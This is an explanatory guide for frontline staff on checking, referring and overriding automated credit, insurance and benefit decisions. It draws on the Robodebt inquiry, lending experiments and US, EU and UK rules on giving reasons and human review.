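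The result may rest on an affected group of only about 190 people across three versions of the experiment, if the survey's 23% also holds for the 813 participants. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI did not account for the pattern. But the managers had not been randomly assigned to their employers, and none of them was advising a customer. The interviews still make the mechanism easy to believe. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass describes a firm that named its AI agent Kevin. When there is an error, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake. Nobody can discipline the agent, and the question draws attention away from whoever approved the work.

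### When people go against the output

Some experiments find much less deference to machines. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments on algorithmic advice in public-sector decisions, with between 605 and 1,345 participants (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*). Participants overrode the advice when other evidence contradicted it, contrary to what automation bias would predict. But they were more likely to follow the advice when it matched ethnic stereotypes. This pattern suggests a risk, but does not by itself establish that serving civil servants behave this way.

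People may be fairly good at using contrary evidence they can already see but much worse at looking for it, which would help reconcile these results with the others. In the public-sector experiments, participants had evidence that contradicted the advice. Chan's participants had to ask for the explanation, and the managers in the document experiment had to look for errors under time pressure. If that is right, the German traffic light puts advisers in the worse position of having to look for evidence, because it hides the score and other data by default.

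Staff may be more likely to check a result that surprises them. An adviser who already thought a customer looked like a bad risk may see no reason to open the file when the system shows a red light. Average figures can hide this. If staff question 10% of all refusals, they might be questioning 15% for one group of customers and 5% for another of the same size. A good test would give working advisers the same wrong outputs and vary whether the contrary evidence is already on the screen and whether the output fits a stereotype about the customer. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the type of task and the degree of automation also influence whether people follow a system too much or too little, so a result from one job may not apply to another.

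### What staff knew in the Robodebt scheme

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, some frontline staff could see that the results were wrong and understood why. The government used the scheme to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare. It began in 2015 and relied heavily on income averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry.

Averaging spreads a person's yearly income evenly across the year. Suppose a student earns $13,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaging divides the $13,000 over 26 fortnights, which gives $500 a fortnight. It then counts $500 of income in every fortnight the student was on benefits, and produces a debt the student does not owe.

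The Commission concluded that the scheme's use of averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with the income rules in Australia's social security law. The government kept raising debts based solely on averaging until November 2019. In 2020 it decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

The Canberra Times reported evidence given to the Commission by Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland until July 2017. She said that staff at Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, had earlier used averaging sparingly and had instructions to check discrepancies between tax records and declared income. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove that a debt was wrong, so management had in effect moved the check from staff to customers. Staff who passed on a wrong debt under those instructions were not necessarily showing automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?*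 draws the same distinction for armed forces, where the use of a flawed system may result from leaders' decisions rather than the operator's bias.

Taylor emailed the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, about the problem in February 2017. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* says the email described a "very dramatic change" in how the department assessed income and calculated debts. The email also alleged that Centrelink was effectively "stealing" from its customers, according to The Northern Daily Leader. The newspaper also reports that the Commission found Campbell was uninterested in hearing about problems, no matter who raised them.

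Other staff gave similar accounts anonymously. In a submission published by Riotact (2023), a former Centrelink employee wrote that colleagues at one service centre had considered averaging illegal and unfair from the first day. Many of those who wrote to the Commission feared repercussions. A former compliance officer who gave evidence under a pseudonym spoke of a "total obsession" with performance targets and said managers effectively told staff to keep quiet about their concerns. It is hard to test what anonymous witnesses say they thought at the time, but the Commission also concluded that averaging was illegal.

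Catherine Eagle, a welfare rights solicitor in Perth, told the Commission about a young woman with a $12,000 debt who took her records to a Centrelink office. Eagle said staff told the woman that they could not help and that she should pay, and suggested that she borrow the money (The New Daily, 2022). The woman went to a payday lender. This account is second-hand and does not establish whether the staff believed the debt was correct, had no power to change it or were afraid to try.

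A later inquiry into public servants' conduct found that fear was part of the explanation. InDaily's *Robodebt public servants 'lost their way' and broke rules* (2024) reports the inquiry's finding that intimidating senior leaders had created a culture in which employees felt unable to raise risks. Some senior people had also delegated unsustainable amounts of work to junior staff and later used this to deflect their own accountability.

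Neilson (2026) reported in July that Jeannie-Marie Blake, another compliance officer, had sued the Commonwealth in Australia's Federal Court over her treatment. Blake alleges that she objected to averaging because casual workers earn different amounts each fortnight, and that she was mistreated after raising concerns and taking part in the Commission.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of them about frontline staff. It called on Services Australia, the agency now responsible for Centrelink, to consult these employees genuinely when designing and introducing new programs. It also recommended that staff be able to give feedback openly, that managers have a process for reviewing and answering it, and that the agency's senior executives spend some time serving customers.

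## When to question, refer or override a decision

Employees cannot investigate every refusal, and most would be upheld if they did, so a short check in a fixed order is more realistic. The employee looks at the inputs, asks what the form could not record, and compares the stated reason with the file. The employee can then accept the result, correct the data, refer the case or, with the right authority, override the result, and should write down why. Staff can check the inputs for every refusal, since this takes only a minute or two. They can save the other steps for customers who dispute the result, mention something new or receive a reason that doesn't seem to fit them.

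### Checking the inputs

Data errors are usually the easiest to put right. Suppose the nurse earns €2,900 a month but typed €1,900. An adviser with her payslip can see the mistake, correct the entry and run the application again. Income, employment dates and existing debts are worth checking even if the system's reasons don't mention them.

A sensible rule is to change an entry only when a document shows that it is wrong, and to keep the old value on file. An adviser who adds expected overtime to the nurse's income and then adjusts her rent until the light turns green is steering the system towards a result. If the mistake is in the credit bureau's data, the adviser can't correct it, but can tell the nurse which entry to dispute and ask whether the bank will run the application again afterwards.

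### Looking for facts the form could not hold

Accurate entries can still produce a misleading result. The system correctly recorded no salary for the man whose severance payment would last until his pension. But his adviser told Züger and colleagues that it would always give a negative result in such a case unless someone entered the circumstances differently. The parents who wanted a mortgage while on parental leave had a similar problem, because a form that asks for current pay doesn't show whether a drop is temporary or permanent.

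Züger and colleagues use the term "special case handling" for recognising that the system can't properly assess a case and dealing with it another way. They think these customers would most likely have received inappropriate decisions without such exceptions. An exception needs stronger grounds than a feeling that the customer is reliable. In both cases the adviser could name a specific fact that affected repayment and that the system did not have. The customers could also prove it, one with a severance agreement and a pension notice, the other with a letter from an employer giving a return date.

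Staff use their time better by looking for facts the system lacks than by reassessing those it already has. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) compared loan officers with a machine learning model in small-business lending and found that the model was substantially better at processing hard information, such as accounting figures.

The Chinese small-business lender whose officers contributed less when they were tired also shows what officers can add. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved there in 2024. For each application, an AI model recommended approval or refusal, an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company assigned the application at random to an officer, who met online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the colleague handling the application before deciding. The model had recommended refusing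 about 61% of these loans, and on average the officers lent more than it recommended, at lower interest and for longer. The researchers estimate an average profit of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with 12,109 if the company had followed the model.

The officers' changes added an average of 0.2 yuan of profit for every 100 yuan lent, but reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans. The officers did better when their notes recorded that relatives would help with repayment, or explained a lawsuit or an odd pattern in the borrower's cash flow. One officer noted, for example, that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation that was now finished. Notes of either kind were associated with an extra 0.4 to 0.5 yuan of profit for every 100 yuan lent.

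In a conference discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Liu questioned how the researchers estimated profit under the model's recommendations. They assumed that a borrower who defaulted would also have defaulted on the model's terms. If an officer approved a larger loan and its size caused the default, the calculation still assigns a default to the model's smaller loan. The sample also contains no refusals, so it can't show how often officers turned away good borrowers. The researchers got similar results when they looked only at loans with little risk of default, but the study is still a better guide to which facts help than to how much money they are worth.

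In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested discretion in a randomised experiment with 428 companies that let business customers pay later and used a credit-scoring platform to decide how much credit to allow. Half of the companies received a slider for adjusting the recommended credit limit, with an instruction to use their expertise and private information. These companies increased their departures from the recommendations by 18% more than the others did. Their customers' later payments and credit scores also improved more, but only among private firms that had neither public accounts nor a social media presence. For other borrowers, discretion made no detectable difference to risk, apparently because the platform already had enough information about them.

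Staff should be careful with facts that arrive only in a customer's well-written letter, since an employer's letter or a bank statement is harder to polish. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, an online summary of research by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, describes an experiment with 59 professional evaluators and 1,000 small loan applications. When 15–30% of applicants used a language model to write their applications, the evaluators approved more of the qualified borrowers and defaults did not rise. When 60–75% used one, the applications became so alike that the evaluators put in less effort, approved loans more cautiously and made worse decisions.

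### Comparing the stated reason with the file

If the system gives "length of employment" as a reason but the contract shows that the customer has had the same job for nine years, the start date may be wrong, the code may belong to a different person's application, or the model may treat long employment in a way nobody at the branch expects. Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated applicant with the 24-year-old account shows that a strange reason can still accurately describe how the model reached its decision. A mismatch therefore justifies a question to the underwriter, but it doesn't prove that the decision is wrong.

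The best evidence for this step comes from *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment by Lu, Hongchang Wang and Yingjie Zhang. Loan evaluators first judged each application on their own, then saw an algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had about the applicant (limited or rich) and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. The final decisions were better than those made by either the evaluators or the algorithm alone. Seeing the rationale increased the benefit of working with the algorithm when evaluators had rich information, but reduced it when they had little. A plausible reason is that evaluators with little information couldn't check the rationale against much else, so it persuaded them without helping them judge the application.

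In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu says that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which loan officers corrected its mistakes. Officers were more likely to disagree with the algorithm when the factors in its rationale seemed inconsistent with one another, and those disagreements were much more likely to improve the decision. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. By Lu's account, the researchers varied whether officers saw the rationale, although the article's introduction gives the impression that they urged officers to question the AI. Seeing the rationale hardly changed how often officers disagreed, but it helped them choose the right cases. It also led to fewer refusals of qualified borrowers without a significant rise in risky approvals.

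Lu and Zhang found much the same in an earlier experiment at a large Asian microloan company, reported in *1 + 1 > 2?*. Compared with the machine alone, human involvement reduced defaults only when evaluators had both extensive information and the machine's explanations. In W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025), Lu says the evaluators' rethinking also tended to reduce the gender bias caused by the AI.

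The microloan evaluators were professionals and had a file to compare with the explanation. This may explain why these results seem to conflict with the online experiment, in which explanations failed to stop people following wrong advice. An adviser who sees three reason codes and no file is in a worse position than the evaluators were, so a bank that wants advisers to catch errors should probably give them both the reason codes and the file.

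Urging staff to take charge may also help. Lu's summary describes another microlending experiment in which a prompt presented the evaluator as the main decision-maker and the AI as an aid. Evaluators who saw the prompt processed information more deeply and felt more responsible. The quality of their decisions didn't fall, but the summary doesn't report that it improved.

### Who may correct, refer or override

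If the inputs are correct, the customer has no relevant new information and the stated reason matches the customer's file, the employee should accept the result, even if it seems harsh. Otherwise, the next step depends on the employee's authority, which varies by employer and should be set out in writing.

| Step | Authority it needs | What an employee without it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an entry | Permission to edit the application, and a document that supports the change | Send the document to someone who can edit it and ask for a new run |
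| Correct bureau data | Only the bureau has it | Tell the customer how to get a copy and dispute the entry |
| Refer | A rule that lets staff send clear refusals to an underwriter, as well as doubtful cases | Ask a supervisor to refer it, and tell the customer how to request a review |
| Override | Written authority for that type and size of case | Give the underwriter an opinion with the evidence attached |
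| Record the reason | Access to the customer's file | Email the supervisor and ask for the note to go on file |

An adviser who cannot override a decision can therefore still influence the outcome, mostly by writing a good referral. "Please look at this one again, nice couple" gives the analyst no facts to check. For the man with the severance payment, a useful note might read: "No salary until 1 October. Severance of €30,000 received, statement attached. Pension of €1,900 a month from 1 October, notice attached. The form has no field for either." (The amounts are invented.) The analyst can check each statement in a few minutes and see why the automated result is unreliable.

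Telling the customer that they can ask for a review is as important as writing the note. If an adviser can't refer a case and doesn't mention the review, they have in effect made the refusal final.

The person who overrides a result should record what the system recommended, the new decision, and the fact that justified the change. The Chinese lender requires officers to write down their reasons for every decision, including those that agree with the model. Lu recommends that banks also set rules for when staff may override a result, and regularly review how overrides affect wrong approvals and wrong refusals.

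### When human judgement makes the result worse

An adviser to business customers told Züger and colleagues about an application that the adviser thought was fine. Someone in the credit department objected that the bank had once had a default in the customer's sector and therefore didn't lend there. The adviser said that a machine's decision has no such subjective "flavour" and is based only on the figures, which can be an advantage or a disadvantage.

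One remembered default is very weak evidence that a sector is risky. If 5% of borrowers default in every sector, a bank with 20 loans in a sector has a 64% chance of seeing at least one default there (1 − 0.95²⁰). An analyst who consistently avoided sectors with a past default would have to avoid most of them. In practice, analysts act on the defaults they remember, so two customers with the same figures can get different answers depending on who opens the file. If the bank has good reason to avoid a sector, management should write that into the lending rules, where someone can test it and staff can explain it.

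A useful test is whether the analyst would apply the written reason to every customer in the same position. "Approve if documented savings cover the months until a documented pension" passes easily, but "Refuse because we once lost money in this sector" fails, as does a bad feeling about the customer. Yet a financial researcher told the German team about a lender that refuses even a consumer loan that looks good if an employee has a bad gut feeling. The researcher had heard this from the lender's representative at a conference, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

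Personal ties and pressure to approve loans cost the Chinese lender money. When the officer and the borrower came from the same hometown, the officer's contribution to profit was about 1 yuan lower per 100 yuan lent. It was about 0.7 yuan lower when the officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues. The company displayed everyone's progress on a large screen in the meeting room, which probably added to the pressure.

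The researchers also looked for algorithm aversion. One officer told them that after more than ten years in the job "we have better judgement than the model". Officers contributed about 1.5 yuan less per 100 lent when the borrower also had loans elsewhere. The researchers regard these as complicated cases in which the model has the advantage and officers should defer to it. Officers also contributed about 0.5 yuan less when they asked for documents the model had already processed, such as financial statements.

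That last result is weak evidence against checking inputs. The researchers inferred aversion from the requests rather than measuring it directly, and some officers may have asked because something already looked wrong. The link was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers included all their other measures in the same calculation. Besides, checking that someone copied an income figure correctly is different from deciding afresh how much that income should count, which officers have little reason to expect to do better than the model.

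Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, show how much accuracy people can lose by underusing good advice. They asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to approve or deny simplified versions of real applications, with a bonus of ten cents for each correct decision. Those who learned only whether the AI's score was above or below 50% were right 4 percentage points more often than those who saw the exact score, and 6 points more often than those without AI. They were also about 7% faster. Participants with less industry experience gained more from the AI, apparently because they were more open to relying on it.

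This is a point in favour of the German traffic light, which also replaces a score with a simple signal. It applies to routine cases, though, because Dreyfuss and Hoong designed their experiment so that participants knew nothing useful that the AI did not. An adviser who has just heard about a severance payment has useful information that the AI lacks. The signal also has to change at the right point, since participants' decisions were less accurate with the boundary at 30% or 70% than at 50%.

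People do worse still when they replace the machine instead of checking it. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020) studied a US car-loan company that randomly assigned applications to a machine or to human underwriters. According to the paper's slides, there were about 2 million applications, which led to 140,000 loans. The machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit and defaulted 6.8% less often. The human underwriters offered lower interest rates, partly because they had an incentive to underprice loans to win business from competitors. The experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the same people had reviewed the machine's doubtful cases.

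A lower price or a riskier loan can sometimes benefit the employer. In the slider experiment, discretion led to worse credit risk among customers whom several suppliers were competing for, but also to more orders. Costello and colleagues point out that people may be pursuing sales as well as low risk, while the model addressed only risk. Staff who override for commercial reasons should say so in the record. Otherwise a later reader will assume they judged the customer to be safer than the system estimated.

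Human discretion can also be unfair without anyone intending it. In *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu summarises a study of microloan evaluators who favoured women, partly out of preference and partly because of their beliefs about women. Simulations suggested that removing either source of bias would make lending fairer and raise the platform's profits. Algorithms trained on the evaluators' biased decisions showed less bias than the evaluators did. A bank that encourages overrides should therefore compare how often staff grant them to different groups of customers, because exceptions that favour one group hold everyone else to a stricter standard.

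### Whether referrals are worth the time

Suppose a bank's automated system refuses 1,000 applications. Fifty of the refusals are wrong, meaning the bank would have approved those customers if it had known all the facts. Staff refer 100 cases to underwriters, including 30 of the wrong refusals. Each referral takes 15 minutes, so the 100 cases take 25 hours. The underwriters reverse 27 of the 30 wrong refusals, but they also reverse 7 of the 70 correct ones.

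| | Without referrals | With referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 50 | 23 |
| Wrong approvals | 0 | 7 |
| Total mistakes | 50 | 30 |

The 25 hours come to about 56 minutes for each wrong refusal put right, which sounds like a bargain. Whether it is one depends on what the seven wrong approvals cost. If a correct approval earns the bank €500 on average, a wrong one loses €1,500 and an hour of staff time costs €60, the bank gains

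27 × €500 − 7 × €1,500 − 25 × €60 = €1,500

That would pay for another 25 hours of work, which would have to cover the time staff spend deciding which cases to refer, so far left out of the calculation. Spread over 1,000 refusals, that is 90 seconds each. On these figures the bank can afford a quick look at the inputs of every application but not a thorough investigation. The estimate of 15 minutes per case may also be too low. If each case took half a day, which is closer to the German analysts' pace, the bank would lose a great deal of money on referrals.

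Nearly all the benefit of referring cases comes from choosing the right ones. In the example, 30% of the cases staff referred were wrong refusals, compared with 5% of all refusals. If staff had picked 100 cases at random, they would have found about five wrong refusals. At the same error rates, the underwriters would have corrected four or five of these and wrongly approved nine or ten other applicants. Referring all 1,000 cases would have led to 95 wrong approvals and left five wrong refusals in place, twice as many mistakes as the system made alone. Telling staff to "challenge the system more" is therefore poor advice unless they also learn what to look for.

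Better underwriting would also pay. Cutting the wrong approvals from seven to three would save €6,000, while correcting the three wrong refusals that the underwriters missed would earn only €1,500. A clear referral note with documents probably helps underwriters avoid both kinds of error.

Customers may weigh these results differently from the bank. Twenty-seven people get a loan they should have had from the start, and some of the seven may end up with debts they can't repay. Another 20 were wrongly refused and never had a review, and neither they nor the bank knows the refusal was wrong. The bank can estimate how many such people there are only by having underwriters check a random sample of the refusals that staff did not refer. In public benefits, where a wrong refusal can leave someone unable to pay the rent, a review can be worthwhile even if it costs the agency far more than it recovers.

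The calculation also treats each mistake as separate, though many will share a cause. If eight of the 27 corrected refusals involved parents on leave, the bank can add a field for the date they return to work, and the next parents won't need a referral. Züger and colleagues ask whether lenders document and analyse the system's wrong decisions and use them to improve it. They warn that if lenders don't, the system's quality will stagnate and staff may become less willing to follow its recommendations.

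## What the law requires customers to be told

If a refusal stands, with or without an underwriter's review, the customer will usually ask why. US lenders must give refused applicants the main reasons for the decision, whether a person or a computer made it. European rules depend more on how the decision was made, and often give the customer the right to ask for a person to review it. These duties fall on the lender, insurer or agency rather than the individual employee, but what an employee says can fulfil a duty, create one or put the employer in breach.

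### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a US law against discrimination in lending. Congress hoped that requiring lenders to give reasons would make them less likely to discriminate, and that refused applicants would learn from the reasons. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the original argument, which gives a short residence in the area and a recent change of job as examples of useful reasons.

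Suppose the delivery driver completed his application on 1 March. Under the rule and commentary in the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the lender has 30 days, until 31 March, to notify him of a refusal in writing. The notice must either state the specific reasons or tell him that he can ask for them. If it doesn't state them, he has 60 days to ask, and the lender then has 30 days to answer. The lender may give the reasons orally, but must then tell him that he can have them confirmed in writing. A call-centre worker who tells him why he was refused may therefore be giving the legally required statement of reasons.

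Regulation B requires the lender to name the principal factors in its decision, though according to its commentary, naming more than four is unlikely to help. "You didn't meet our internal standards" and "your score was too low" are not sufficient reasons, although they are the easiest answers for staff to give when the screen shows only a red light.

The reasons must also come from the part of the process that produced the refusal. If the driver passed the scorecard but an underwriter refused him, the reasons must be factors that the underwriter reviewed. If the underwriter refused him after his score fell into what the commentary calls a gray band, the reasons must come from both the score and the review. If a fixed rule refuses everyone with a past bankruptcy, the lender must disclose the bankruptcy as a reason.

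A refusal letter can contain two similar lists, one of factors that lowered the customer's credit score and one of the lender's reasons for the refusal. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which governs the use of credit bureau data, requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it (five if one is the number of recent inquiries). These factors cannot replace the lender's reasons. The driver's letter might list high card use as a factor in his bureau score and short employment as the lender's reason. An employee who read him the score factors as the reasons for the refusal would lead him to pay down his cards, which would not address his short employment.

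PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that when a lender refuses a borrower after checking rental history, the borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained the record. The FCRA requires a disclosure if the record came from someone other than the applicant or the lender's own files. If the borrower uploaded their own rent receipts, the lender has no outside source to disclose, but ECOA still requires it to give its reasons for the refusal.

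An employee can also refuse credit without meaning to. If a customer asks what mortgage she might get and the employee describes the terms she could qualify for, the bank may treat the conversation as an inquiry. If the employee looks at her record and tells her that her bankruptcy rules out a mortgage, the bank has denied an application and owes her a notice. If a customer mentions that he is retired and the employee tells him not to bother applying, that is a breach in itself, because it discourages him on a ground that the Act protects.

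A lender that received 150 or fewer applications in the previous year may give the whole notice orally. A business with revenue above $1 million has to ask in writing if it wants written reasons.

### What became of the US guidance on AI

The CFPB once explained in two circulars how these rules apply to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that a lender could not use a model too complex for it to give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions, and that failing to understand its own model was no defence. Lenders that used a separate method to explain a model had to be able to check that the explanations were accurate, which is difficult when two such methods disagree.

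The second, Circular 2023-03, dealt with vague reasons. The CFPB (2024) said that if a model refused someone credit because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason, even if the lender believed that the profession affected future income. If a lender cut a credit limit because of where the customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

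Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents, and described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". A list by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, still showed both as withdrawn in April 2026. Staff could easily miss the withdrawal, because the CFPB's page for the 2022 circular still had no note of it in July 2026.

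That may explain why *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) says the CFPB issued a Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026. The circular reportedly advised that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons. No such circular appeared in the CFPB's *Recent updates* in early December, although that list may not include circulars. Liput's description closely matches Circular 2022-03, so the number and date may be mistakes. A lender should not cite Circular 2026-03 in a policy or training manual unless it can obtain the text from the CFPB.

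The withdrawal changed the legal duty less than it might seem, because the circulars were never binding and mostly applied wording that remains in Regulation B and its commentary. A lender still fails to comply if it ticks the closest reason on a sample form instead of stating the factor it actually used. The larger change is that the CFPB is cutting enforcement back to what statute requires. But state attorneys general and other federal agencies can still act, and customers can sue under some of these laws. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how consumers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn guidance in court.

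The CFPB's April 2026 amendments to Regulation B also left the rules on notices unchanged. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, lists three subjects that the amendments cover: unintentional discrimination, statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* strongly criticises the amendments but confirms that the notice rules did not change. The amendments took effect on 21 July 2026, and a lawsuit seeks to overturn them.

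For staff, the most relevant change is to the rule on discouragement. The rule now covers only words and images, and only if the lender knows or should know that they would lead a reasonable person to expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* confirms that the list of prohibited examples still includes the remark to the retired customer and interview scripts that discourage protected groups.

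A separate rule of May 2026 removed reasons for denial from the data that lenders report about small-business loans, which could cause confusion. According to the CFPB's *Regulations and policy*, that change concerns data collection and reporting. Lenders still have a duty to give reasons to the business itself.

### Insurance and benefits in the United States

ECOA applies only to credit, but the FCRA's notice rules cover anyone who takes adverse action based on a consumer report, including insurers. The notice must name the agency that supplied the report and state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it. It must also tell customers that they have the right to get a free copy of the report and to dispute errors. An insurance agent who tells a customer to ask the credit bureau why their premium is so high is therefore sending them to the wrong place,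 although the bureau can correct errors in the data.

A higher price can count as adverse action even on a first policy. In *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), the US Supreme Court decided that the price charged should be compared with what the customer would have paid if the insurer had not considered their credit at all. Suppose that price is $1,000 and the customer with the best credit pays $850. Someone charged $1,100 must receive a notice, but someone charged $950 need not, even though the best credit would have saved them another $100. An agent therefore can't infer from the absence of a notice that credit made no difference to the premium.

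Many states require more of car and home insurers, following a model law from the National Council of Insurance Legislators. Under the model, an insurer that takes adverse action because of credit information must tell the customer up to four main reasons. These must be clear enough for the customer to identify the basis of the decision, so "poor credit history" is too general.

Several states regulate who may refuse treatment requests in health insurance. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. An AI tool may assist, but it must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not just data about groups. Texas prohibits firms that review treatment requests from using an automated decision system to make an adverse decision, even in part.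 Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgement.

A call-centre worker handling a denial in these states needs to know which professional made it. Telling the customer "the system denied it" would either misdescribe the decision or reveal that the insurer had broken the law. If the file doesn't include a name, the worker should therefore report the case. Members of most private employers' health plans also have a federal right to the specific reasons for a denial and the plan terms behind it. If the plan refused treatment as medically unnecessary, it must explain the clinical judgement or offer to do so free of charge.

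In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required agencies to notify welfare recipients of the reasons and give them a chance to be heard before ending their payments. A system that stops payments first and leaves recipients to prove a mistake afterwards would have trouble meeting that standard.

States are also extending their AI rules to staff who deal with existing debts. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Colorado's Department of Law has expressly included loan servicing and debt collection in its definition of financial services.

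### European data protection law

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people in the EU have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Companies can still automate such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the customer explicitly consents. When the decision is automated on the basis of a contract or consent, the customer can contest it, give their own view and ask for a person to intervene. A law that authorises automation must contain its own suitable safeguards.

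Article 15 also requires the company to give customers who ask "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision and its likely consequences, normally within one month. The company can take two more months for complex requests. The customer doesn't have to use legal language, so an adviser who hears "I want to know how your computer worked this out" should pass the question on as a request for access.

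In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a case in which one company calculated a score and another used it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her Schufa score. When she asked Schufa for details, it told her the score and described the method in general terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. Schufa argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

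The Court disagreed. Calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. Otherwise the customer could be left without an explanation of the score, because the lender would not know how it was calculated and the bureau would not have to explain it. The Court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on the score for this rule to apply. A bank that refuses almost everyone below a certain bureau score is clearly covered, but one that treats the score as one fact among many can reasonably argue that it is not. The bureau may therefore have to explain the nurse's score while the bank explains how it used the score, so her adviser should give her contacts for both.

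In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court decided that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, nor would a description too general to show her how her data had been used.

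The Court suggested that a company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the bank refuses the nurse after her yellow light, it could tell her that the missed phone bill raised her estimated risk from 4.7% to 14.2%, and that without it she would have been below the 6% limit for automatic approval. She could then check whether she had missed the bill. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. The bank can't decide this itself, so an adviser can't settle the matter by telling a customer that the information is confidential.

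### The new European rules on credit and AI

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) gives borrowers a broader right to human intervention than the GDPR does. Under Article 18, a consumer may ask for it whenever the credit check involves automated processing of personal data, while the GDPR right applies only when the whole decision is automated. National laws that implement the directive apply from 20 November 2026, generally to consumer loans of up to €100,000, so they would normally cover the nurse's €15,000 car loan but not a mortgage.

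The nurse can therefore use this right even if an analyst looked at her yellow case. She can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses the loan, it must tell her without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also say so and tell her how to ask for a human assessment, which should help customers who don't know they can ask for a review. If the refusal was based on a credit database, the lender must also tell her the result and identify the database.

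The EU's AI Act will add duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. These include AI used to assess people's creditworthiness, to price life and health insurance, and to decide on essential public benefits. They do not include AI used for car and home insurance. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. Providers must design the system so that these people can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias and disregard its output. Organisations must also tell people when they use such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

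An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, is in a different chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems. The provisions that classify systems as high-risk were also postponed, so customers will probably struggle to rely on the article before December 2027. Once it applies, a person significantly harmed by a decision can ask the organisation to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right exists only where other EU law does not already provide it, so borrowers will often have a better claim under the credit directive.

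### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, which took effect in February 2026. Companies may now automate most decisions with significant effects, even if none of the old exceptions applies. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including the health records that life and health insurers use.

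In return, the company must give the customer information about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention. The customer can still request meaningful information about the logic involved. Unlike American law, the Act does not prescribe a list of principal reasons. But the Consumer Credit Act 1974 requires a lender that refuses credit because of information from a credit reference agency to tell the applicant so and name the agency.

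*Explaining decisions made with AI*, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wrote with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020, covers what customers may want to know in more detail than the Act does. Besides the reasons for a decision, it covers who is responsible for it, what data went into it and whom to contact for a review. The guidance is not binding, but it is a better guide than the Act to the questions an adviser is likely to hear.

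| Rules | What the customer must be told | When | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit (ECOA) | Specific main reasons, or the right to ask for them | Within 30 days, normally in writing | No general right |
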